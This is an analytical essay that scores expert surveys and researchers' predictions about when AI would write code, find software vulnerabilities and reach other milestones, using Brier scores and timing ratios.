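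Ten years is a fair summary of the middle of the group, but individual experts disagreed widely. In 2016, their estimates of when the chance would reach 50% ranged from one year to 25, and their probabilities for the next ten years ranged from 0% to 100%. In 2019, the estimates ranged from two years to 100.

### Why the 2016 median is both 8.2 and 10

Grace and colleagues list a median of 8.2 years for the Python milestone. AI Impacts' *2016 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2016), a fuller report on the same survey, gives 10 years. Both figures are correct; they differ because they are medians of different things.

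The 10-year figure is the median answer among the 17 people who said how many years it would take to reach a 50% chance. The 8.2-year figure is the point at which the average probability across all 36 people reached 50%, so it is the median of their combined forecast rather than of their individual answers.

The middle answer and the combined forecast can give different dates. In a group of three, one person might be certain the event will happen within two years, another might give it a 50% chance within ten, and the third might give it 10% within ten and 50% within thirty. The middle answer is ten years, but the average probability at ten years is (100 + 50 + 10)/3, or about 53%, so the combined forecast reaches 50% a little sooner. Confident optimists pull the combined date forward, while the middle answer would be the same if the optimist had said nine years instead of two.

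The 8.2-year figure uses more of the data, but the 10-year figure is easier to interpret. Anyone comparing the surveys should use the same kind of figure for both. Comparing 8.2 years in 2016 with 10 in 2019 would make researchers look more pessimistic partly because the two figures are calculated differently.

### How far off were they?

Codex became public in July 2021, about 5.1 years after the first survey and 1.75 years after the second. The timing ratio for the combined 2016 forecast is 5.1/8.2, or 0.62. The table gives the ratios for each version of the forecast, calculated to July 2021 and to May 2024, when GPT-4o solved 90% of HumanEval at the first attempt.

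| Forecast of a 50% chance | Years predicted | Ratio for July 2021 | Ratio for May 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016, averaging probabilities | 8.2 | 0.62 | 0.97 |
| 2016, middle answer | 10 | 0.51 | 0.80 |
| 2016, median shape and scale | 15.0 | 0.34 | 0.53 |
| 2019, averaging probabilities | 7.8 | 0.22 | 0.59 |
| 2019, middle answer | 10 | 0.18 | 0.46 |
| 2019, median shape and scale | 8.5 | 0.21 | 0.54 |

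Every ratio is below 1, so the milestone came sooner than predicted. July 2021 is the better date for the milestone because the question asked about simple algorithms and set no success rate. Measured against that date, the 2016 forecast overestimated the wait by a factor of 1.6 to 3, and the 2019 forecast by a factor of 4.5 to nearly 6.

The 2016 forecast was about feasibility, so its comparison date should be slightly earlier than Codex's release. If OpenAI could have built such a system a year before it released Codex, the ratio for the 8.2-year forecast falls from 0.62 to about 0.5, which makes the forecast look worse.

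The second group benefited surprisingly little from answering later. By autumn 2019, more than three years had passed, OpenAI had published GPT-2, and Codex was 21 months away. Yet the median answer was still ten years, which moved the expected date from 2026 to 2029. Even the most optimistic of the 11 people who named a year thought it would take two years to reach a 50% chance, so all 11 dates were too late. In 2016, at least five of the 17 had said five years or less.

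Zhang and colleagues nevertheless counted Python among the 13 of 18 milestones whose forecasts had moved earlier. That result depends on how the answers are combined. Their method moves the date from May 2031 to April 2028, while averaging probabilities makes it almost three years later instead of earlier.

There is good reason to distrust the 2031 figure, because it implies a wait of 15 years, while the median respondent in both 2016 groups gave a 50% chance within ten. The apparent progress since 2016 therefore comes mostly from an implausibly late starting point. The 10-year probabilities, which rose from 50% to 70%, are better evidence of growing optimism, but Zhang and colleagues found no statistically significant change for this milestone in any of their tests.

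Six people forecast this milestone in both surveys, and whether their combined date moved later or earlier also depends on how their answers are combined. Averaging their probabilities moves the date from mid-2024 to late 2026, while using the median shape and scale moves it from early 2029 to mid-2028. Neither shift means much with so few people.

The stricter wording in 2019 could account for some of the delay. Somebody who expected the system to be feasible in 2026 might reasonably have added up to a year for building it, and more for the possibility that no laboratory would try. For example, AI had still not beaten the best human players of Angry Birds by 2022, and Zhang and colleagues thought this might be because no large organisation had seriously tried. But the wording could explain the whole shift in the middle answer only if respondents expected a gap of more than three years between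 feasibility and publication.

The 2019 forecast was about eight years too late. The wording also can't explain this error, because respondents were asked about a public achievement, and Codex was one. The change in wording does make it hard to say whether researchers had become more pessimistic since 2016.

### Does Codex count?

These ratios assume that Codex met the milestone, which is disputed. Levermore (2023) counted it as met when scoring the 2016 survey's forecasts of specific tasks, and thought the experts had done fairly well. Zach Stein-Perlman of AI Impacts objected that the question required a particular kind of system working in a particular way, and that large language models didn't qualify.

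Levermore thought the problem was the training data. Under the question's terms, the system gets only a specification and some examples, but Codex had been trained on a huge amount of public code, which contains many implementations of quicksort. A model trained on hundreds of copies of the answer may be able to reproduce it without being able to work it out.

Levermore replied that "given" refers to what the system receives with the task, after its training is over. If the question was meant to limit training, he argued, it would have described a system "trained only on" those materials. He compared it to another milestone, beating the best players of the video game StarCraft "given a video of the screen". He took this to mean that the AI could train on anything, as long as it saw only the screen while playing. He said he could be persuaded otherwise. Stein-Perlman later deferred to him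 on a separate milestone about sorting long lists, but still felt strongly that language models shouldn't count.

The rest of the questionnaire has evidence for both sides. A question about the board game Go specifies "training only on as many games as the best Go players have played", which supports Levermore's side because the survey's designers evidently knew how to restrict training when they wanted to.

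Another question supports Stein-Perlman's view. It is about when a system could translate speech in a new language "given only" subtitled films in that language, and it includes a note that the system may have training data for other languages. That note would be unnecessary if "given only" didn't apply to training. The question about sorting long lists uses "given" in a similar way. It is about a system that learns to sort "without being given the form of the solution", and it includes a note that an earlier network had got much of that information from its training examples.

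Few respondents could have made these comparisons, because each saw only four of the 32 questions. Someone who answered the Python question had about a one in ten chance of also seeing the one about sorting. Most had to interpret "given only" without comparing questions. In 2016, when well-known systems learned one algorithm at a time from examples, many may have imagined something much closer to Stein-Perlman's reading than to a model trained on most of the world's public code.

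If Codex counts, the 2016 forecast was too late. If it doesn't, and no laboratory could yet build a qualifying system by December 2026, the forecast was too early. In that case, at least 10.5 years would have passed, compared with the 8.2 years forecast, giving a timing ratio of at least 1.3.

That stricter version is nearly impossible to check. It depends on whether a laboratory could build a system that derives quicksort from examples without ever having seen sorting code, and laboratories have little reason to try. July 2021 is therefore the more useful date for scoring, since it marks a public event and matches what most people would now understand by a machine writing simple Python. But a score based on that date depends on accepting Levermore's reading.

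### Finding a serious vulnerability

The 2019 survey added a more demanding task involving code. Respondents predicted when a machine-learning system would find a serious vulnerability (a flaw that an attacker can exploit) in widely used software, mainly by reading the software's code. Finding one usually means understanding code that somebody else wrote.

The 12 people who named years gave median estimates of three years for a 10% chance, six for 50% and ten for 90%. The 15 who gave probabilities put the chance at 10% within one year, 50% within five and 80% within ten. The two groups' answers were fairly close, and both methods of combining them gave a 50% chance by about the end of 2024.

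AI had done this by November 2024. That month Google announced that its AI agent Big Sleep had found an exploitable memory error in SQLite, a database program built into many phones and web browsers. The developers fixed the flaw before it reached an official release, so a strict judge might say the vulnerable software was not yet in wide use.

A later date, August 2025, avoids that objection. That month the American defence research agency DARPA announced the results of a two-year contest for autonomous security systems. DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025) reports that the entrants' AI-driven systems found and repaired real vulnerabilities. This date is also open to question, because if a system combines a language model with conventional testing tools, it may be unclear whether it found a flaw "primarily" by using machine learning to read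 code.

Whether we use November 2024 or August 2025 hardly affects the score. Measured against the six-year median, the timing ratio is about 0.85 for the first date and 0.97 for the second. It would be lower if there was an earlier discovery that attracted less attention. Although the forecast about Python made in the same weeks was very poor, this one was very good on present evidence.

### Winning at DEF CON

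The survey's other new question about computer security was about the Capture the Flag finals at DEF CON, an annual hacking conference in the United States. Teams defend their own programs while breaking into their rivals' programs to steal hidden pieces of data, called flags. Respondents had to predict when a fully autonomous system would be able to beat the best human team, provided that the humans made no substantial use of AI tools.

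The form of the question made a large difference here. The 16 people who named years gave medians of three years for a 10% chance, five for 50% and 12.5 for 90%. The 21 who gave probabilities put the chance at 2% within one year, 20% within five and 50% within ten. The first group therefore gave the event a 50% chance of happening by autumn 2024, while the second gave it 20%. The combined forecast reached 50% in late 2027 by either method.

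Humans were still winning in August 2025. Carnegie Mellon University's *Carnegie Mellon's Hacking Team Wins Fourth Straight, Record Ninth Overall DEF CON* reports that the university's team won that year, as it had in 2022, 2023 and 2024. The people who expected an even chance within five years were therefore too optimistic, with a timing ratio of at least 5.8/5, or about 1.2. If an autonomous system became able to win at the August 2026 final, the ratio would be about 1.4. We can't yet judge the ten-year forecast, which runs until autumn 2029.

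A student contest in 2026 gives some idea of how autonomous systems compared with human teams, though it tested defence and was not part of DEF CON. The New York Times' *AI and humans battle it out in a cybersecurity showdown* (2026) reports that Anthropic entered up to 32 AI agents, which worked with little human help against ten teams of eight students. The agents came seventh out of 11. The field is moving fast, so this one result is weak evidence of what later models could do.

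The condition about human teams may eventually make the question impossible to settle at a real final. Once the best teams all rely on AI tools, the autonomous system will have no eligible human opponent, and someone would have to arrange a separate match.

The answers to the security questions suggest that these researchers were not too cautious about code across the board. Their forecasts were far too late for writing simple programs, about right for finding vulnerabilities and, in one of the two groups, too early for winning a hacking final.

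### Replacing AI researchers

Neither survey asked about automating the job of programmer. The closest question, in 2016, was about automating the job of AI researcher, which involves writing a lot of code but also choosing what to investigate and interpreting the results. The job would count as automatable once unaided machines could do it better and more cheaply than people, whether or not employers actually replaced anyone.

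The median answers were 25 years for a 10% chance, 50 years for 50% and 100 years for 90%. People who gave probabilities were far more sceptical, with medians of 0% within ten years, 1% within 20 and 10% within 50. Grace and colleagues published combined forecasts by the region where respondents had taken their first degree, with the 50% date 80 years away for Europe, 109 for Asia and 124 for North America.

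Researchers expected their own job to outlast most others in the survey. They gave a 50% chance that surgeons' work could be automated within 30 years, and the same chance that truck drivers' work could be automated within ten.

Expecting machines to write Python code in about ten years can be consistent with expecting an automated AI researcher in 50 or more. AI Impacts warns against comparing tasks with similar-sounding jobs, because a job includes many tasks and a machine must do all of them. In its example, machines should be able to prove publishable theorems before they can replace mathematicians. The same applies to writing quicksort and replacing professional programmers.

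Machines could not do the whole job when the first deadline passed in June 2026, so the median forecast of a 0% chance within ten years was right. Its Brier score was a perfect 0, but the question was easy for anyone who thought the job was decades from automation. The 50-year forecast can't be tested yet. Its timing ratio is at least 10.5/50, or 0.21, so the forecast could still prove far too late, about right or too early.

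The forecast of 1% by 2036 already looks much too low. Anthropic said in September 2026 that Claude led about a quarter of its AI research and development. That is far from doing all of it without people, but 2036 is still almost ten years away.

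## Was the accuracy of the 2016 survey skill or luck?

The 2016 survey's Python forecast was about five years too late, yet the survey as a whole has a good reputation. Levermore and the blogger Scott Alexander graded all 32 of its milestones in 2023. Levermore gave the forecasts a fairly good score, and Alexander called their accuracy "mind-boggling". But for most of the milestones, the year by which respondents gave an even chance of success had not yet arrived. The forecasts look much worse when judged by the survey's ten-year deadlines, which passed in mid-2026.

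### A score of 0.21

Levermore used forecasts from respondents who gave the years by which each task would have a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of being feasible. He scored them in February 2023, about six and a half years after the survey. Since "feasible" meant that a top laboratory could do the task within a year, he used the forecast probability that each task would be feasible 5.5 years after the survey, then allowed one more year for somebody to do it publicly. The forecasts implied that about nine of the 32 milestones would have happened. He judged that 10 had, with a 90% interval of 7 to 15.

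Nobody had stated a probability for 5.5 years, so Levermore rounded each forecast down to the last stated probability it had reached by then, with 10% as the minimum. This gave 24 forecasts of 10%, seven of 50% and one of 90%. The squared errors add up to 6.80, and dividing by the 32 forecasts gives a Brier score of 0.21.

Six milestones account for 4.86 of that 6.80. For each, the rounded forecast was 10% and the task had been done, which adds 0.9², or 0.81. One was writing Python. The others were transcribing speech, filming a scene from a new angle, explaining a game-playing machine's moves, and answering two kinds of open question.

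Rounding increased the error of the Python forecast. Respondents had put the chance at 10% after three years and 50% after ten, and a straight line between those points gives 10 + 40 × 2.5/7, or about 24%, after 5.5 years. The squared error is then 0.57, which is still more than twice the 0.25 for a 50% forecast and the seventh largest of the 32. Levermore thought his rounding penalised the experts unfairly, but interpolating every forecast in this way leaves the overall score almost unchanged, at 0.22. Interpolation lowers the error on tasks like Python but raises it on tasks like beating the best players of Angry Birds, where the forecast rises from 50% to 80% and nobody had succeeded.

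To test whether the experts had judged the overall speed of progress well, Levermore scored two hypothetical groups. One expected everything to take 1.5 times as long and scored 0.27. The other expected everything 1.5 times sooner and scored 0.29. Interpolating instead of rounding narrows their gaps with the real forecasts, which then score 0.22, compared with 0.23 for the slower group and 0.25 for the faster one. Experts who expected everything to take 1.5 times as long would therefore have done almost as well.

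He also shuffled the forecasts at random among the milestones, to test whether the experts knew which tasks would come first. His single shuffle scored 0.31, but the average over all possible shuffles is 0.27. About one shuffle in nine scores at least as well as the real forecasts, so the comparison is weak evidence of skill. Giving all 32 milestones the same 28% chance, roughly the experts' own average, would have scored 0.22. The experts were about right on how many tasks machines would master, but they showed little ability to predict which ones.

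The score also depends on who judges which milestones have been met. In the online discussion of Levermore's post, *Scoring forecasts from the 2016 Expert Survey on Progress in AI*, Alexander persuaded him to stop counting a win at the video game StarCraft as achieved and to accept that AI could explain its moves in a game. These changes moved the score from 0.19 to 0.21. Counting a good school history essay as achieved would have made it 0.24. If Levermore had also rejected Codex, as Stein-Perlman wanted, the score would have returned to 0.19. Zhang and colleagues were much stricter, counting only two of the 2016 milestones they followed as met by January 2022, whereas the forecasts implied about four.

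### The same questions in 2022

In *Through a Glass Darkly*, Alexander compared the year each milestone happened with the year the median respondent gave it a 50% chance. The experts' predictions were too early for six milestones and too late for six. Only Angry Birds fell outside the range between the 10% and 90% dates.

Grading in 2023 made that balance easier to reach, because a milestone expected in 2026 could already have come early but couldn't yet be late. All six milestones that came sooner than predicted, including the Python milestone, had been expected in 2026. Nine others expected that year were still undecided.

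Alexander lost confidence in the experts when he saw a repeat of the survey. For the *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022), AI Impacts put almost identical questions to authors from the same two conferences between June and August 2022, and got 738 responses. By Alexander's count, nine milestones had happened by 2023, and the new respondents had expected all nine to happen later than they did. Eight happened before the date by which respondents had given them even a 10% chance.

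AI had already done some of these tasks when people answered. Respondents expected AI to write simple Python code in 2025, four years after Codex. They expected it to play well enough to win the World Series of Poker in 2027, although the program Pluribus had beaten top professionals in 2019.

Perhaps respondents assumed that nobody would ask about a task AI had already done, so they read the question as asking for something harder. Alexander checked this against five more milestones that, in his judges' opinion, ChatGPT met when it came out a few months after the survey. AI had not already done these tasks when respondents were asked, but the median forecasts were still between four and ten years. Respondents also predicted the order of the tasks poorly. The correlation between the predicted and actual order was only 0.1 to 0.2.

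### Always ten years away?

Alexander argues that respondents mostly name a number of years that sounds reasonable. They say "six years" or "ten years" for a task that seems hard but possible, because a shorter answer would sound naive and a longer one defeatist. Such answers sound equally sensible whenever they are given, so if AI happens to manage the task in 2023, "seven years" looks prescient from someone who said it in 2016 and foolish from someone who said it in 2022.

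In AI Impacts' summary of the 2016 survey, 15 of the 32 milestones have a median forecast of exactly ten years. They include writing quicksort in Python, assembling any Lego set, outrunning the fastest humans over five kilometres and composing a Top 40 song. Experts who had thought about each of these separately would be unlikely to reach the same number for all of them.

Other respondents, who had to give probabilities for fixed years, often disagreed. Their median chance within ten years was below 50% for seven of those 15 milestones, exactly 50% for five and above 50% for three. Alexander was especially impressed that the experts had predicted the history essay for 2023, exactly when he judged that it happened. But 2023 was the median answer of the 20 people who named years. The 22 people who gave probabilities put the chance at only 25% by 2026.

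The effect persists in later surveys. Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, looked at the raw answers from 2023 about automating the job of shop assistant. People asked for probabilities put the chance at 50% by 2043. Of the people asked to name the year when the chance would reach 50%, about 85% named a year before 2043. Changing the form of the question turned a typical forecast into an extreme one, so most people probably had no settled view before they were asked.

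The constant-distance explanation can be tested. Between the 2016 and 2022 surveys, respondents' dates should have moved six years later if they always predicted milestones the same number of years away, and not at all if they had firm dates in mind and learned nothing new. Alexander found a median shift of three years, halfway between the two.

The median hides large differences. For a few tasks, including Python, the date moved earlier:

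| Task | Median year for a 50% chance, 2016 survey | Same, 2022 survey | Change in distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outrun the fastest humans over 5 km | 2026 | 2032 | 10 years, then 10 |
| Answer questions with no settled answer | 2026 | 2032 | 10 years, then 10 |
| Write simple Python | 2026 | 2025 | 10 years, then 3 |
| Match the best entrants in the Putnam mathematics contest | 2051 | 2027 | 35 years, then 5 |
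| Prove theorems fit for top journals | 2066 | 2037 | 50 years, then 15 |

Respondents in 2022 had evidently noticed progress in code and mathematics, but they underestimated it for Python, where the correct forecast was zero years. Forecasts of machines that outperform people at every task didn't stay a constant number of years away either. According to AI Impacts, the date for a 50% chance moved only from 2061 in the 2016 survey to 2059 in the 2022 survey, so the predicted wait shrank by about eight years.

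The 2023 survey is a further test because ChatGPT had come out since the 2022 survey. If respondents had kept each task the same number of years away, every date would have moved one year later. Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues report in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* that dates instead moved earlier by an average of one year, with 21 of the 32 repeated tasks moving earlier. Respondents do react to news, at least when it is very widely discussed. Even so, 15 of the 18 tasks that could be compared with 2016 had later dates than in that year's survey.

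Experts who give the same waiting time in successive surveys aren't necessarily guessing. Suppose someone believes that a task has about a 7% chance of being solved in any given year, whatever has happened before. In 2016 she should forecast an even chance of a solution within ten years, and if nobody has solved the task by 2022, she should give the same forecast again. This reasoning can explain the forecasts for the five-kilometre race, but not the forecasts that poker and Python were still to come, because machines had already mastered both.

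Alexander's explanation is therefore about half right. Habit and round numbers strongly influenced the forecasts, and the 2016 dates for medium-hard tasks were good in large part because of when the survey took place.

### The ten-year deadlines

The fixed-years answers from 2016 allow a cleaner test because respondents directly stated a chance for mid-2026, so there is no need to round, interpolate or fit a curve. Adamczewski found that the curves used in earlier analyses could turn a respondent's 90% into 99.98%.

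Zhang and colleagues published the ten-year medians for 20 of the milestones, each based on answers from 12 to 29 people. The table shows the squared error for each milestone if machines could do it by mid-2026 and if they couldn't. A task first done in the second half of 2026 also counts as possible by mid-2026, because a laboratory was able to do it within a year of June. "Open" marks a milestone scored both ways.

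| Subject | Milestone | Chance given in 2016 | Met? | Error if met | Error if not |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code | Write simple Python | 50% | Yes, disputed | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Mathematics | Match the best Putnam entrants | 5% | Yes | 0.90 | 0.00 |
| Mathematics | Prove theorems fit for top journals | 5% | Doubtful | 0.90 | 0.00 |
| Language | Transcribe speech | 70% | Yes | 0.09 | 0.49 |
| Language | Translate like an untrained bilingual | 50% | Probably | 0.25 | 0.25 |
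| Language | Write a good history essay | 25% | Yes | 0.56 | 0.06 |
| Language | Explain a machine's moves in a game | 30% | Yes, disputable | 0.49 | 0.09 |
| Language | Handle telephone banking | 40% | Open | 0.36 | 0.16 |
| Speech | Read aloud like a voice actor | 50% | Open | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Images | Group unfamiliar objects | 50% | Yes | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Images | Recognise an object seen once | 25% | Open | 0.56 | 0.06 |
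| Games | Win the World Series of Poker | 70% | Yes | 0.09 | 0.49 |
| Games | Beat professional testers at all Atari games | 50% | Yes, disputed | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Games | Beat the best StarCraft players | 55% | Open | 0.20 | 0.30 |
| Games | Beat the best Angry Birds players | 90% | Open | 0.01 | 0.81 |
| Robotics | Fold laundry like a shop employee | 55% | Open | 0.20 | 0.30 |
| Robotics | Assemble any Lego set | 58% | Open | 0.18 | 0.34 |
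| Arts | Compose a Top 40 song | 28% | Open | 0.52 | 0.08 |
| Arts | Write a bestseller | 1% | Open | 0.98 | 0.00 |
| Science | Work out the laws of a virtual world | 20% | Open | 0.64 | 0.04 |

Several of the disputes don't affect the score, because a 50% forecast gets 0.25 whether or not the milestone is met. One is the argument over Codex. Another is over Atari, where Zhang and colleagues accept a 2020 program called Agent57 as meeting the milestone, but Levermore and Alexander do not. A third is over translation, where three bilingual friends of Levermore's still thought in 2023 that they were better than AI.

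It is fairly safe to count the essay milestone as met. Levermore had rejected it because teachers gave ChatGPT's essays poor marks, but he agreed in the discussion that the chatbot Microsoft released soon afterwards passed. The case for counting the milestone on explaining game moves is weaker, because Levermore was convinced partly by ChatGPT's account of its own Scrabble moves, while the question covered any game that a machine can play well.

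The Putnam is a mathematics contest for North American undergraduates. In November 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek reported that its model DeepSeekMath-V2 had scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 problems, on which the best human entrant scored 90. Those problems had been public for almost a year, but AI has since done as well on new problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students. In July 2025 every model failed the hardest Olympiad problem. A year later several AI systems got a perfect 42 out of 42, according to Planned Obsolescence's *Hurtling through 2026* (2026).

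The theorem milestone is harder to judge. The survey defined it as a machine that "routinely and autonomously" proves publishable theorems and also comes up with them. According to Planned Obsolescence, AI agents had settled more than a dozen open questions by August 2026, and formal proof checkers had confirmed the results. Quanta Magazine's *AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis. What Happens Now?* (2026) reported in October on a proof that human experts had worked through.

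A proof of the Riemann hypothesis itself, an 1859 conjecture about how irregularly the prime numbers are spread, followed in November. MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026) describes how a mathematician, Alpöge, guided the search and how Anthropic's Claude made a crucial suggestion late in the argument. These theorems are clearly good enough for top journals. But a strict judge could still say that the survey's milestone hasn't been met, because this proof wasn't autonomous, since Alpöge guided it, and the Riemann hypothesis was somebody else's conjecture.

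The experts' 20 probabilities add up to 8.3 expected successes. Machines had met nine of the milestones by December 2026, or ten if the theorems count. If none of the unresolved milestones has been met, the experts were again nearly right about the total. Their score would still be poor, at 0.27 without the theorems and 0.32 with them, because they gave low chances to several milestones that were met and high chances to several that weren't.

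Other outcomes for the open milestones change the result as follows:

| Open milestones | Score if the theorem milestone is not met | Score if it is met |
|---|---|---|
| All fall the way that suits the forecasts best | 0.22 | 0.26 |
| None met | 0.27 | 0.32 |
| All met | 0.35 | 0.40 |
| All fall the way that suits the forecasts worst | 0.41 | 0.45 |

Always answering 50% would have scored 0.25. If the theorems count, the experts did worse than that whatever the outcomes of the remaining tasks. If the theorems don't count, the experts may have done better, but only if machines could beat the best Angry Birds players, which the experts had given a 90% chance.

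Reversing other rulings improves the scores slightly. Every score in the table falls by 0.02 if we decide that AI can't explain its moves, and by about 0.045 if we decide that it couldn't match the best Putnam entrants. Getting back to Levermore's 0.21 with none of the open milestones met would require rejecting both of these and the theorems. AI Impacts gives slightly different medians for two milestones, 65% for transcription and 70% for StarCraft, but using them changes the score by at most about 0.01.

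### Code compared with other subjects

The experts' forecasts were by far the least accurate for mathematics. Respondents who gave years in 2016 expected AI to write simple Python in 10 years, reach Putnam level in 35 and prove publishable theorems in 50. The timing ratio was 0.51 for Python and at most 0.27 for the Putnam, taking November 2025 as the date. For theorems, it would be about 0.21 if the Riemann proof counts. Respondents expected the Putnam milestone to come 25 years after simple Python, but it came just over four years after.

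Researchers corrected this mistake sooner than the one about code. In 2019, people who gave probabilities put the chance of reaching the Putnam milestone within ten years at 50%, up from 5% in 2016. The 2022 respondents predicted 2027, which was only about a year and a half too late. Progress on theorems remained hard to predict even over short periods. In January 2026, *Hurtling through 2026* gave only about a 20% chance that AI would write a paper good enough for a top mathematics or computer science journal by the end of the year. By August its author thought the prediction had been beaten "in spirit", though some readers doubted that AI could explain its results well enough to write the paper alone.

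Code and mathematics may both have come early because a program can check the work, by running tests on code or verifying a formal proof. A model can therefore practise on a huge number of problems and learn from what works. Few respondents in 2016 would have had reason to give this advantage much weight, since the language models that benefited from it didn't exist yet. Automatic checking can't be the whole explanation, because Codex learned mainly by predicting the text of existing programs.

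Forecasts about language were mixed. The 70% for transcription was good, but the 25% for essays was poor. The median chance of AI answering factual questions within ten years was 50% for both simple facts and open-ended questions, and 40% for questions with no settled answer. Levermore and Alexander agree that AI could do all three by early 2023. The Python forecast was too cautious, but so were many others about tasks that turned out to suit language models.

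The experts were almost exactly right about poker, which they expected to take three years and which took slightly over three. They were too optimistic about StarCraft, where they gave AI an even chance of beating the best players by 2021. DeepMind's AlphaStar reached the top 0.15% of players on the European server in 2019 but didn't beat the best. Robotics also lagged behind the forecasts at first. The experts gave laundry folding an even chance by late 2021, but Levermore found that no robot had matched a shop employee by February 2023.

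Some of these failures may reflect a lack of interest. Academic groups with little computing power won most of the Angry Birds competitions, and by 2026 the leading laboratories were using other games to show what their models could do. Claude Fable finished Pokémon FireRed in about 50 hours that June, without special training for the game. Levermore guessed in 2023 that if top laboratories had tried a year earlier, they would have had a 40–50% chance of achieving two of four neglected milestones: Angry Birds, laundry, learning Atari games in 20 minutes, and mastering Go from no more games than a human plays. The survey asked what laboratories could do if they chose to, so the experts may have been more accurate on those tasks than the public record shows.

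## What did computer scientists and AI laboratories predict?

The surveys went to machine-learning researchers in general, most of whom had probably never tried to build a program that writes programs. People who had tried, or who ran laboratories that might try, published their expectations in papers, essays and interviews. They often explained how they thought machines would learn to program but seldom said when, and only one of the statements with a known text and date includes a year.

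### Most code by 2040

In December 2017, Billings, McCaskey and colleagues at Oak Ridge National Laboratory, a research centre of the US Department of Energy, predicted in *Will humans even write code in 2040* that machines would write most code by that year.

Billings and colleagues gave the example of one researcher asking another how hot a cup of coffee will be after ten minutes, "under standard assumptions". The second researcher must work out the assumptions, recognise that the heat equation or a set of measurements will give the answer, write the code, and report a temperature with a margin of error. Billings and colleagues thought a machine might be able to do the second researcher's work by 2040. They divided that work into stages: understanding the problem from ordinary language, defining the code, generating it and optimising it. Different hardware might suit different stages, such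 as brain-like chips for choosing the algorithm and quantum computers for optimising the code.

They believed the main technologies already existed. DeepCoder could assemble small programs, and AutoML software could design machine-learning models. The Eclipse Foundation, which publishes free programming tools, had generators that could produce a project's data structures, its user interface and the layer between them. Other software could draft structured lists of a subject's concepts, which people would never have had time to compile. Scientific code libraries were adopting standard interfaces, so a user had to understand the physics but not the library. If people still had to write some code, they might spend more time using autocomplete and code recommendations than typing new lines.

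Autocomplete, which Billings and colleagues mentioned almost as an afterthought, is what grew into Copilot, the first widely used product.

They were also right that adoption would be quick. Earlier attempts to make scientific computing easier, such as the programming language Chapel, had mostly failed to change the field. Billings and colleagues pointed out that scientists had to learn those languages and install their tools, but would need to do neither with a machine that accepts plain English. Four years after Copilot's preview, the AI users in Sonar's survey attributed about two-fifths of their code to AI.

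The predicted date of 2040 was much too late for the leading companies, and probably for the industry as well. The ratios below count 22 years from December 2017 to the start of 2040.

| Whose code | When AI wrote most of it | Years taken | Timing ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google's, counting half as "most" | Autumn 2025 | 7.8 | 0.36 |
| Google's, requiring more than half | April 2026 | 8.3 | 0.38 |
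| The whole industry's | Not shown by December 2026 | About 9 or more | About 0.4 or more |

Even if the industry takes until the end of 2028 to pass the halfway mark, the ratio will be only 0.5. These ratios are lower than the 0.51 to 0.62 for machine-learning researchers' 2016 forecasts about simple Python, using the two more natural ways of summarising their answers.

A low timing ratio may be unfair to a forecast that something will happen "by 2040", because an event in 2026 also happens by 2040. If Billings and colleagues meant that they were almost certain of it by then, they could have expected it much sooner. They didn't give a probability, and their wording varies. They wrote in the abstract that machines "will" write most of their own code, but used only "might very well" and "might be as common as" in the introduction. The paper therefore has a timing ratio but no Brier score.

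The title suggests a stronger prediction, that people will not write code at all. That has not happened yet, since a quarter of Google's new code in April 2026 did not come from AI, but the deadline is more than 13 years away.

Billings and three colleagues also made a forecast about self-driving cars in the same sentence as their forecast about code. To show how common machine-generated code might become, they compared it to self-driving cars "in the next couple of years". Self-driving cars were still rare in 2020, so that forecast was too optimistic, whereas the one about code was too pessimistic.

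### Goals without a deadline

In July 2016 OpenAI, then less than a year old, advertised for experts to work on four problems, one of which was building an agent that could win online programming competitions. Sutskever, Amodei and Altman (2016) wrote in *Special projects* that a program able to write other programs would be very powerful, but they suggested no method or date.

OpenAI's models outscored every team at the ICPC World Finals nine years later. Progress came late in that period. In *How OpenAI Trained for Its Big Coding Victory* (Crouse, 2025), the company's research lead Ahmed El-Kishky recalled that GPT-4's attempts at such problems were bad enough to crash the computer that tested them.

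The finals of AtCoder, a Japanese contest website, are closer to what the 2016 advertisement described. Understanding AI's *An OpenAI model crushed top human programmers at a world coding competition* reports that in 2025 the Polish programmer Przemysław Dębiak narrowly beat an OpenAI model in the division for open-ended problems. In 2026 an OpenAI system solved all five problems in the division for exact solutions and beat every human finalist, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's AI beats every human at AtCoder, a top competitive programming contest* (2026). The 2026 match was an exhibition at an event OpenAI sponsored, but the human finalists were among the best in the world.

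OpenAI achieved its goal, but this should not count as a successful forecast, since a laboratory may advertise a problem whether it expects to solve it in three years or has no idea how to start.

*The Three Pillars of Machine Programming* (2018), a position paper by Gottschlich, Carbin and colleagues at Intel Labs and MIT, described a future in which "everyone programs computers". It divided the work into intention (finding out what the user wants), invention (devising the algorithms) and adaptation (making the program run well on particular hardware and repairing it later). It predicted that this would take a large community of researchers "years of hard work", which is too vague to test as a forecast.

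Intel's later article *The Three Pillars of Machine Programming Provide Core Concepts for Research Advances* came closer to giving a timeline, saying that fully automated systems "may be more than two decades away". The article is undated. It gives the world's population as 7.8 billion, which suggests about 2020, but scoring the forecast would require a known starting year. "May be more than" also sets only a tentative minimum. AI can't yet do the whole of a programmer's job, which is consistent with this forecast and many others.

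### Searching for programs

Most program-synthesis specialists expected machines to write programs by searching through possible ones. The 2017 survey of the field by Gulwani and colleagues has separate chapters on trying programs systematically, solving logical constraints and searching at random, as well as one on learning from examples.

Gottschlich and colleagues wrote that the search for programs was hard to scale "beyond a dozen or so lines of code", even with a small set of building blocks. They considered problems from programming contests and university programming courses an open challenge. Their most promising remedy, which DeepCoder already used, was to train a neural network to predict which programs were likely for a given goal, so that the search could ignore the rest.

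SketchAdapt, a system MIT researchers presented in June 2019, shows how the specialists wanted to divide the work between neural networks and search. A neural network wrote the outline of a program and left blanks where it had low confidence, and a search procedure filled them in by guessing and checking. "Neural nets are pretty good at getting the structure right, but not the details," Armando Solar-Lezama, one of its designers and a co-author of the Intel paper, told MIT Brain and Cognitive Sciences. After training on three-line programs that transform lists of numbers, SketchAdapt could write correct four-line ones, but much longer programs took too much computation.

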